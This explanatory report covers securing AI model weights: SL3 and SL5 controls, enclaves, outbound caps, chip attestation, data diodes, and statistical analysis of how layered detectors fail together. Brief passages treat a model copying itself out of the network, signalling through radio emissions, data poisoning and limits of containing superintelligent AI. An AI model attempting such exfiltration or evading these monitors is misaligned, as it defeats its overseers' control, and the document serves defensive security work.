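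| | RAND's SL3 controls | SL5 draft | Secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 262 controls | 43 controls, plus rules for buildings | Design for a purpose-built site |
| Work it protects | Any work with the weights | Training, research and internal use | Running trained models |
| Timescale | 6 to 12 months | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch on | Possible now, according to RAND |
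| What should hold if other layers fail | One of two independent layers, under RAND's 2024 definition of SL3 | A hardware cap on outbound data | One-way links that software cannot reverse |

### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND adapted its SL3 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that contains the rules on separating duties and protecting logs. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 report listed 38 vectors. The new list presumably omits some that a crime syndicate or a lone insider could not carry out, such as a military takeover.

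A developer would need to add about five controls a week to finish in 12 months, or ten a week to finish in six. This seems realistic only for a company that already has many of the controls. Companies that sell to the US government often do, because the government's security requirements draw on the same catalogue.

Many of a scheme's controls may rely on the same login system, so the number of controls doesn't show how well the scheme would survive a compromise. A developer should therefore record which administrator, login system and supplier each control depends on.

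Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully meets even SL3, according to Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A newsletter by attacksurfaceai, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates the leading companies' security slightly higher, as broadly equivalent to SL3.

### The attacker in the SL5 draft

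The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote its draft with engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government security specialists. The acknowledgments include Jason Clinton, who defended Anthropic's arrangements with its data-centre partners, but he may not endorse the whole draft.

The draft assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. This adversary can take years and spend up to $1 billion on one operation, using access that a state has built up over decades. That budget is about five times the training cost RAND cited for Gemini Ultra, so a thief who spent it all would have to value the model far above what it cost to train. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that has almost automated AI research and whose models are worth more for its own research than for sale to customers.

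The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider. Many defences against state attackers would work against such a model, but this version adds none specific to it.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A developer that waited until it needed SL5 might find no suitable chips, because manufacturers design security features into chips long before they sell them.

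### An isolated network with weight enclaves

The draft's main network is air-gapped but can span several sites, including offices. Customers could not reach a model on this network over the internet, so a developer would have to sell access to less sensitive models.

This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for systems that need direct access to the weights. They are used for training, inference, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments designed by AI models run in confined environments elsewhere on the main network. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account on the main network might be able to query the model, but not to start a new program in the enclave that holds its weights.

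An air-gapped network still has to take in training data, software and documents. An attacker could plant text in them that corrupts a model during training or manipulates it later. The draft therefore requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and to have people review whatever it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so the other layers should not assume that the model is trustworthy.

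### A cap that does not depend on detection

Hardware at the enclave's boundary should limit how fast data can leave, even if all other safeguards fail, an intruder controls every server inside and no alarm goes off. The draft gives no figure for this limit and lists the right thresholds among its open questions.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs to release. Developers can keep the cap low by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or by reducing the output before it leaves. For example, if a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the output by 90% and allows a cap ten times lower.

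Removing the reasoning leaves the only full record inside the enclave, where an intruder could change it. The enclave could send out a hash of each piece of reasoning as soon as the model finishes it, so reviewers could detect later changes.

Copies too large for the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but doesn't list any. A drive carried by courier bypasses the cap, so it needs its own layers of protection, such as approval by two people, a numbered seal and a decryption key sent by another route.

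### Layers that back each other up

The draft pairs several safeguards so that if one fails, the other should still work. The last column of this table is an inference from the design.

| If this fails | This should still hold | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a theft over the network | Hardware cap on outbound data | A thief who takes an encrypted drive and its key |
| One encryption device | A second device from another supplier | A component that both devices contain |
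| Encryption between nearby buildings | Hardened, alarmed conduit around the cable | An insider at either end |
| The computer that controls an AI chip | The chip's own protection of its memory | Malicious firmware on the chip |
| One authorised person | A second person who approves or watches | Collusion |
| Shielding around the room | Shielding around the rack | A technician who leaves both open |

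**Encryption devices.** Traffic between distant sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series. If E₁ and E₂ are the two devices' encryption methods and k₁ and k₂ are their keys, the message on the cable is

E₂(k₂, E₁(k₁, message))

An attacker who breaks the second device's encryption finds only data that the first device has encrypted. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each device. The chance of breaking both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% if the two chances are independent, but it could remain close to 5% if both devices contain the same faulty chip.

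The draft requires different companies to make the two devices but doesn't prohibit the devices from using the same chip or software library. It also doesn't require different administrators, so one person could misconfigure both. The draft requires two suppliers for the same job only for these devices. For other components, it calls for a range of suppliers where feasible.

The second device also makes the link less reliable, because a device that fails closed blocks all traffic when it breaks. If each device is out of service 1% of the time, the link is down about 2% of the time. The draft leaves backup arrangements as an open question.

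**Dual authorization** requires two people to approve privileged operations on the protected models or their keys. At least one must be a custodian, someone with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances. The defence department's IL6 standard already includes dual authorization, according to myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, so the draft adds only the custodian requirement.

One way to enforce the rule is to split the decryption key. The developer picks a random string a, as long as the key k, and calculates a second string b:

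b = k ⊕ a

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If k is 1100 and a is 1010, then b is 0110. The holders of a and b can recover the key together, since a ⊕ b = k. Neither holder alone learns anything about the key, because every possible key remains equally likely.

A split key doesn't rely on the company's login system, so someone who forged two employees' logins would still lack both halves of the key. The SL5 draft also accepts an ordinary approval system, which a forger might defeat. Requiring a split key for every export of weights would strengthen the rule.

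The draft requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in a protected room. This resembles the nuclear two-person rule, but the draft doesn't require the second person to understand the work. Only custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must stay with visitors throughout, and the developer must log what the visitors do.

### Rules for the rooms

The draft takes most of its building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops someone from following a colleague in. The doors also require a second proof of identity, so a borrowed badge is not enough to get in. Linwei Ding's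 intern could scan Ding's badge at Google because the reader checked only the badge.

Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, and an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying them. The draft therefore calls for shielding around the rooms and around the racks in the weight enclaves. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a 10-billion-fold reduction in power. Metal shielding runs no software, so a network intruder can't switch it off. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks inside shielded rooms need all 100 decibels.

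Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers presumably fall under the five-minute rule. A 15-minute response could be too slow to catch a thief who can carry a drive out in ten minutes.

The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a room meets the rules. If the same executive is responsible for the guards, the door records and the certificate, one dishonest or careless person could undermine all three. The draft raises the question of whether company certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

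### Attestation and the AI chips

An AI accelerator is a specialised chip that does most of a model's calculations. The ordinary computer it is attached to, called the host, usually controls it, so an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the weights from the chip's memory. The draft would make the accelerator a separate layer that protects the weights even from the host.

The owner of the weights first needs to know that the chip is genuine and runs approved software. Attestation can provide this evidence:

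1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, where the host can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, before running that piece.
3. The server that guards the weights' decryption key sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with a key that the host can't reach.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved firmware. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.

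The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old signed statement. Chips often combine the hashes into one running value m:

new m = HASH(old m || HASH(next piece of firmware))

Changing or reordering any piece changes the final value.

The weights arrive encrypted through the host. The accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory, decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. Anthropic has described a related approach, Confidential Inference, as one part of protecting its weights. Irregular, the security company that worked on it with Anthropic, says attestation lets outsiders confirm that a program won't copy or leak what it processes. That is true only if somebody has examined the program thoroughly, because a matching hash proves only which program is running.

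Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators fall short of the draft. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could defeat the accelerator's protection too. Manufacturers also don't promise security against physical attacks, though a state might well open a chip. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's newer Rubin generation offers encryption across a whole rack, which should help meet the draft's requirement to encrypt traffic between chips.

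Developers that use several kinds of chip also face the risk that a thief will target the least protected chip that holds a copy of the weights. Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses alongside Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, do not yet support this kind of protection, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter by elsiejang1.

In what the draft calls a composition attack, an intruder who controls the host runs approved operations in an order that sends the weights out. For example, one operation might read a block of weights, another move a block of memory, and a third send results to the host. Each is harmless in its usual place. No current product prevents this attack. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. Developers could also fuse several operations into one program so that the host can't rearrange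 them. This would not need the manufacturer's help, but it could complicate the developer's own software.

The accelerator's firmware controls its memory isolation, attestation and encryption, so someone who can replace the firmware can disable all three. The chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but someone who stole the signing key could sign malicious firmware, much as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge access tokens. A backdoor added during manufacture could also disable the protections. The hardware cap at the enclave's boundary should keep working after either attack because it doesn't depend on the accelerator.

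The draft calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Sampling is good at detecting a fault in every chip but poor at detecting a few altered ones. If an attacker has modified one chip in a delivery of 10,000, a developer that tests 100 has a 1% chance of picking it.

### Where the SL5 draft leaves auditing

The draft's controls belong to ten of the families in NIST's catalogue, including access control, physical protection and supply chains. None belongs to the audit family, which covers what an organisation logs, how it protects the logs and who reviews them. Logging appears only within other controls; for example, developers must log escorted visits and keep a tamper-evident log of the continuous checks on their chips.

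The draft leaves out audit because it covers only long-term preparations. The prototype *SL5 Control Catalog* explains that the complete standard is meant to build on IL6, which the Defense Department uses for cloud companies that handle secret information. Existing baselines do cover logs. For example, myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 25 audit controls.

Those baselines may not be specific enough for weights. NIST's audit rules let each organisation decide which events to log, so a developer could comply without recording every time a person or program opened a model. The full SL5 standard should name the events to record and require separate administrators for the log and the weights.

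Some audit equipment also takes time to prepare. A developer can install logging software in a few weeks, but it may have to plan a separate cable for the logs, or a second traffic meter, before it builds the data centre.

US organisations have begun to examine the gap between general security standards and what AI sites need. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats training sites as a separate class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. In July 2026 NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations. The legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres.

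### A data centre with one-way links

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable. Two years later, its secure inference data centre report argues that developers could build such a site with proven technology, provided it is used only to run models, not to train them. The design relies on strict partitions, one-way links called data diodes, and formally verified protocols for moving data between partitions.

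A data diode typically has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no path back. Even an intruder who controls the computers at both ends cannot send data the wrong way. A firewall is weaker because it enforces direction through settings, which an administrator or an attacker can change.

A model that answers questions needs one data diode for inbound traffic and another for outbound traffic. Weights can't leak through the inbound diode, but an intruder could still hide them in traffic on the outbound one. The site therefore also needs a cap on output and some check of the answers.

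Diodes would also suit logs. If the model servers send their logs through an outbound diode to a separate store, an intruder on the servers can send false entries but can't delete earlier ones. Someone who breaks into the store can't use the link to reach the weights. The store can't confirm receipt, though, so the servers might have to send each entry more than once and number the entries so that reviewers notice gaps.

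Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input. Exhaustive testing can show this only for the simplest components. A component that takes a 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take roughly 585 years. A proof covers only what the specification includes. If the specification ignores timing, an attacker might still leak data by varying the delay between correct messages.

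Proofs are practical only if the components are small and rarely change, so RAND recommends minimal, purpose-built features. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would constrain how the site operates. These constraints would make it almost useless for researchers who rewrite their code every day, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

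Sella Nevo of RAND had argued for a similar starting point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes small government pilot sites that run models but don't do their main training. In an emergency, the sites could house models that turn out to be critical only after training. Full-scale facilities would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo also wants government teams to attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with an insider's credentials, which would test whether the remaining layers of security hold after one has failed.

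### What the measures cost

The SL5 rules would change researchers' daily work. Researchers could not try out a few lines of code next to the weights, and they would have to take their work to a protected room. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing information as strictly as US government programmes do would make research prohibitively slow. Few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre.

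The draft allows offices on the isolated network and freer experiments outside the enclaves, which should reduce both problems. But it can't avoid them entirely, because a cap on data does little to protect short secrets such as training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* calls compartmentalization the central principle for protecting such methods. A developer that wants to protect its methods as well as its weights will probably have to accept part of the burden Thiergart described.

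Training one model across several data centres is another unsolved problem, because enclaves at different sites can't share a direct network link. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with one exchange of drives a day, but they call the idea speculative. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If none can, the main network could not safely link sites either.

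Staff vetting may be the weakest part of the design. Under the draft, employees fill in a private version of the US government's background form, and the screening is repeated every 18 months for ordinary staff and every 13 months for custodians. But a company can't search government intelligence files, and its adversary has years to recruit someone. Thiergart considers official clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many people who aren't US citizens. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be sufficient and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it proposes. California's law matters most because several leading developers are headquartered there.

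### Whether developers will adopt them, and whether they would work

Sceptics doubt that any practical design could protect a file in daily use for two years against the adversary the draft describes. That adversary can bribe, blackmail and corrupt suppliers, and needs only one route that the designers missed. Security levels also tend to measure how well an organisation enforces its rules, even when the rules have gaps.

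Thiergart accepts that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but argues that containment would buy time and that better security would make attacks much more expensive. This is a good argument for the outbound cap, since halving the rate doubles the time a network theft takes, however skilled the thief. It is a weaker argument for vetting, because one bad custodian who slips through may be enough to undo years of screening.

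Some sceptics also expect companies to reject isolation as too disruptive, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The draft would allow this, because it lets a company choose which building rules apply to the threats it faces and then certify its own rooms. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks suggest that the resistance to isolation is real.

Nevo attributes the resistance to incentives. A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Nevo and the Task Force therefore ask companies and governments to prepare the measures now and decide later whether to use them. Nevo says that creating this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is largely true until a developer turns the measures on, which it will probably do when its models are most valuable and delay would hurt it most.

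The option to switch on SL5 may also come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The draft's target is for SL5 to be available in 2028 or 2029, and switching it on could take up to six months more.

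## How independent separate layers are, and how to argue that one failure is not enough

A second layer adds little if it misses the same thefts as the first. The best-known test of whether separate efforts fail independently comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently, so two or more would rarely be wrong at once.

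### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

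The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, even though the universities were 3,000 miles apart.

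Combining versions still helped a great deal. The last row of this table is a calculation from the 27 failure rates.

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Average single program | About 700 |
| Average group of three, deciding by majority | About 40 |
| The same groups if failures were independent | About 1 |

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had used casual methods and classroom programmers, with too little testing. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, they removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

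Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, and that the Los Angeles study had not tested for independence. They pointed to a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the critics' own. One of the critics had taken part in that study, and it reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

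The reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't show that the excess would be as large elsewhere. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result applied to one small program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Working from the 1986 specification, the agents produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages or agents did not eliminate shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical error about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

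Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. This drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 problems and twelve AI models. Voting among three versions of a program achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three. A developer that uses AI to write its monitoring software should therefore not count two monitors written by the same model as independent.

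A storage log, a camera and a traffic meter differ from each other much more than 27 versions of one program do, so they probably share fewer mistakes of this kind. But they can share administrators, logins and suppliers, which could make them fail together much more often.

### Some thefts are hard for every detector

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained why separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others for any programmer to handle correctly. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so another program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

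Their model carries over to detectors. Let θ(x) be the chance that a detector misses a particular theft x. Suppose two detectors work so separately that, for any given theft, one detector's failure tells us nothing about the other's. The chance that both miss a theft chosen at random is still

P(both miss) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average miss rate and Var(θ) measures how much the miss rate varies from theft to theft. The first term is the answer that independence would give. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every theft is equally hard to detect.

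For example, suppose each detector misses 5% of ordinary thefts and 55% of unusually careful ones. If a tenth of thefts are careful, each detector misses 10% overall. If the misses were independent, 1% of thefts would get past both detectors, but the true figure is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the result as

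P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same cases and negative if each tends to catch the cases the other misses. Two detectors that use different methods can therefore both miss a theft less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the next table, half of all thefts go over the network and half use a stolen drive, and each detector misses 10% of thefts on average.

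| Pair of detectors | Network thefts missed | Drive thefts missed | Both miss, on average | Both miss, if the thief picks the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 18% and 18% | 2% and 2% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| No particular weakness | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 18% and 2% | 2% and 18% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

A claim to this benefit needs evidence. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify claiming negative covariance for a real system, and concluded that engineers must measure the dependence between versions. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

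### Applying the models to security

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the same mathematics to systems that detect intruders. It distinguishes between keeping two defences separate, building them by different methods, and choosing each for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the other. The two encryption devices from different suppliers in the SL5 draft are an example of the second approach, while combining a traffic meter with a door search is closer to the third.

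The two best detectors may therefore make a poor pair if they share a blind spot, and a developer may catch more attacks by pairing one of them with a weaker detector that has different blind spots. An average miss rate doesn't show this, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each detector separately for each type of attack. These measurements also give a cautious upper limit on misses without assuming independence, because two detectors together can't miss more attacks of any type than the better one misses alone. The pair with opposite weaknesses therefore misses at most 2%, even if the worse detector on each route catches nothing that the better one misses.

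Separating teams can make errors harder to find. Boeing decided against using different software versions on its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, whose conversations help them find errors in the requirements. The people who run a storage log and a traffic meter likewise need to discuss what normal use looks like, even though neither group should be able to change the other's records.

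Some security specialists object to any use of probabilities, because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know when an attack will come or what form it will take. They accept that defenders can learn almost nothing from past data about a one-off attack by a hostile government. Model weights are an even harder case because no thefts have been publicly confirmed, so outsiders have no record of incidents from which to estimate miss rates.

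### What a shared cause does to three layers

Suppose a developer has three layers, each of which misses 10% of thefts. If they fail independently, all three miss the same theft 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But suppose a tenth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, such as an outage of the system that delivers every alarm. That cause alone makes all three layers miss the same 1% of thefts.

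With n layers that each miss a fraction q, and a fraction β of those misses due to the shared cause, the joint miss rate is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

| Layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With the shared cause, three layers miss about eleven times as many thefts as independence predicts. A fourth layer barely helps, because it can't reduce the 1% that the shared cause contributes. Halving that contribution would lower the miss rate of three layers to about 0.6%.

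These figures still overstate the protection because they are based on the shared cause arising only by accident. An attacker looks for that cause, and one who can trigger the outage at will gets past all three layers every time, however rarely it happens by chance.

Littlewood and Strigini make this point with the 13 root servers that help computers find internet addresses. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server must do about 13 times the work of attacking one, but an attacker who finds a back door in software common to all 13 has hardly any extra work to do. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, by Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, includes the attacker's effort and the risk from suppliers in its calculations for the same kind of choice.

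More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three layers has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%, or about one a month. A developer could cut this to roughly one every nine years by responding only when at least two layers raise an alarm on the same day, but it would then miss 2.8% of thefts instead of 0.1%, even if the layers were independent.

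The agreement rule is worse still once an attacker has silenced one layer, because both of the others must then catch the theft. Together they would miss 19% of thefts, compared with 1% if any single alarm were enough. Majority voting suits programs that must produce one answer, but a developer guarding weights should investigate every alarm and make each layer accurate enough that its staff can keep up with them.

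### A test for any single compromise

A developer can write the design goal, a working detector on every route after any single compromise, as a condition to check:

for every route r and every compromise c, D(r) \ A(c) ≠ ∅

D(r) is the set of detectors that could notice a theft or misuse on route r. A(c) is the set of detectors that compromise c affects. The backslash means "with these removed", and ∅ is the empty set. The check is to list the detectors on each route, cross out those that one compromise affects, and confirm that at least one is left. The IAEA's older rule that paired devices must not share a failure mode applies the same idea.

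The result depends on how honestly the developer fills in A(c). The set must include every detector that the attacker can silence or feed false data, and everything the attacker can reach from there. If an administrator's stolen password gives access to the login system, and the login system can issue a new password for the log's custodian, then the log belongs in A(c) even though the administrator has no access to it.

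Engineers have long used a diagram called a fault tree for this kind of analysis. It starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A cut set is a combination that is enough to cause the event, and a minimal cut set has no unnecessary members. Suppose the unwanted event is an unnoticed copy over the network, and the storage log and the traffic meter are the only detectors. The log fails if somebody compromises its administrator (S) or the company's login system (L). The meter fails if somebody compromises the network administrator (N) or the same login system. The copy goes unnoticed if

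(S or L) and (N or L) = L or (S and N)

The minimal cut sets are {L} and {S, N}. The first has only one member, so the scheme fails the test. If the meter gets a login system of its own, M, the condition becomes

(S or L) and (N or M)

The minimal cut sets are now {S, N}, {S, M}, {L, N} and {L, M}. An attacker needs two compromises, so the scheme passes. In general, a scheme passes if no minimal cut set has only one member. A developer that wants its scheme to survive any two compromises needs every minimal cut set to have at least three members.

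Passing the single-failure test guarantees that a detector remains after one compromise, but that detector may still miss the theft. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of thefts together miss 1%, but if one is compromised, the other still misses 10%. The developer therefore also needs a miss rate for each detector on each route.

### Four routes against five layers

The next table applies the test to four routes. Answer replay is the check of a model's answers on a second machine. Physical records include cameras, door logs and drive counts. Model-use review means someone checks what people ran and why. In this example, the custodians of the storage log and the model-use records sign in through the company's main login system, while the other three layers have their own login systems.

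| Route | Storage log | Traffic meter | Answer replay | Physical records | Model-use review | Left if the main login system falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee copies weights from storage over the network | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Traffic meter |
| Intruder on an inference server sends weights out | No | Yes, if sent in bulk | Yes, if hidden in answers | No | No | Meter or replay, depending on method |
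| Technician removes drives | Yes, the drive goes offline | No | No | Yes | No | Physical records |
| Authorised user runs an unfiltered model on site for a forbidden purpose | Yes, shows which model was loaded | No | No | No | Yes | Nothing |

On the last route, a single failure is enough to hide the misuse. The badge and login records agree because the user is really in the building. No weights leave, and the replayed answers match. Only the storage log and the model-use review could reveal the misuse, and both depend on the login system. Someone who controls that system can sign in as the custodian of each record and switch both off.

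Giving the custodians of the model-use records a separate login system would fix this case. But the storage log helps only because the user loaded a model they had no approved reason to use. If they ask forbidden questions of a model they use every day, nothing in the log will look unusual, and only the review can detect the misuse, whatever login system it uses. To pass the test for that kind of misuse, a second team would need its own copy of the prompts, collected before the first team could alter them, and its own people to read a sample.

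The inference server has a similar gap. Two cells in its row are marked yes, but the meter catches bulk transfers and the replay catches weights hidden in answers, so there is only one detector for each method of theft. An intruder who compromises the verification server could leak weights through answers with little risk of being caught by the meter. The developer should split this row in two, one for each method, and add a detector to each, such as a second traffic count from another point on the cable and a second verification server run by another team.

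Rows can always be split further, because each route contains variations. A reasonable place to stop is where each detector on a row would work about equally well against every variation in that row. Littlewood and Strigini use the same condition for their types of attack, because the joint miss rate for each type is then the product of the detectors' separate miss rates.

### The structure of an assurance argument

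A completed table is a set of claims that somebody still has to show are true. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how to apply safety cases to advanced AI, traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

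For independent layered monitoring, the top claim could be that if any one item on the dependency list is compromised, theft or misuse by any listed route still raises an alarm, and someone outside the attacker's control acts on it in time. Four sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the list includes every realistic route, and each has working detectors | Searches for stray copies; planted thefts on each route | A red team gets a copy out by a route that isn't on the list |
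| Independence: no single compromise affects every detector on a route | Dependency map; tests with each item disabled | Two layers turn out to share a login, supplier or software library |
| Alarm handling: an alarm reaches someone able and willing to act | Unannounced tests; records of how staff closed past alarms | Staff dismiss a planted alarm, or it travels through a system the attacker controls |
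| Response time: staff stop the theft before the copy is complete | Timed exercises, including nights and holidays | The slowest responses take longer than the fastest possible theft |

All four claims have to hold. Google's detector worked in December 2023, but the company's investigator closed the case against Linwei Ding, so a scheme with perfect coverage and independence would still have failed on alarm handling. The response-time claim has to be different for misuse, because there is no copying to stop before it finishes. The developer needs a separate limit for misuse, such as suspending the user's access within an hour.

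The words "any one item on the dependency list" and "any listed route" make the claim narrower and easier to check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the parts of AI safety cases, has a category for claims that hold only within set constraints. Such a claim is more honest than a general promise of security, but readers need to see both lists, because a developer could make the claim true by leaving out the difficult routes.

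In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of an argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for an example safety case about an advanced AI model. One is that two separate claims rest on the same evaluation method. Another is that the case sets a target of 1 in 10,000 with no derivation of the number and no indication of how confident anyone should be in it. The paper treats an unresolved defeater as a sign of where the case needs more evidence, not as proof that the case will fail.

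The first of those defeaters is a common-cause failure in the argument itself, and a monitoring case could easily contain the same flaw. If the infrastructure team draws the dependency map and the testers use it to decide what to disable, one omission from the map undermines both the map and the tests as evidence for independence. The testers should list what they would disable before they see the map.

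### Dependency maps and planted thefts

A dependency map lists everything each detector needs, including its administrators, login system, software, suppliers, power, location and the path its alarms take. A program can then apply the single-compromise test to the whole scheme. With 60 items and 20 routes, that takes 1,200 checks. Testing every pair of items takes 35,400, which is still trivial for a computer.

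The map contains only the dependencies somebody knew about. Microsoft's consumer signing key was not meant to give access to business mailboxes, so a map based on the intended design would probably have missed the link that Storm-0558 exploited. Testing the running system is the best way to find such errors.

A planted theft is a harmless imitation of a real one, such as copying a decoy file of the same size as the weights to an outside address. The team should plant thefts on each route without warning the people who watch for them. A run of successes proves less than it may seem to, however. If the detectors catch all of n planted thefts, the true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

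1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted thefts, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

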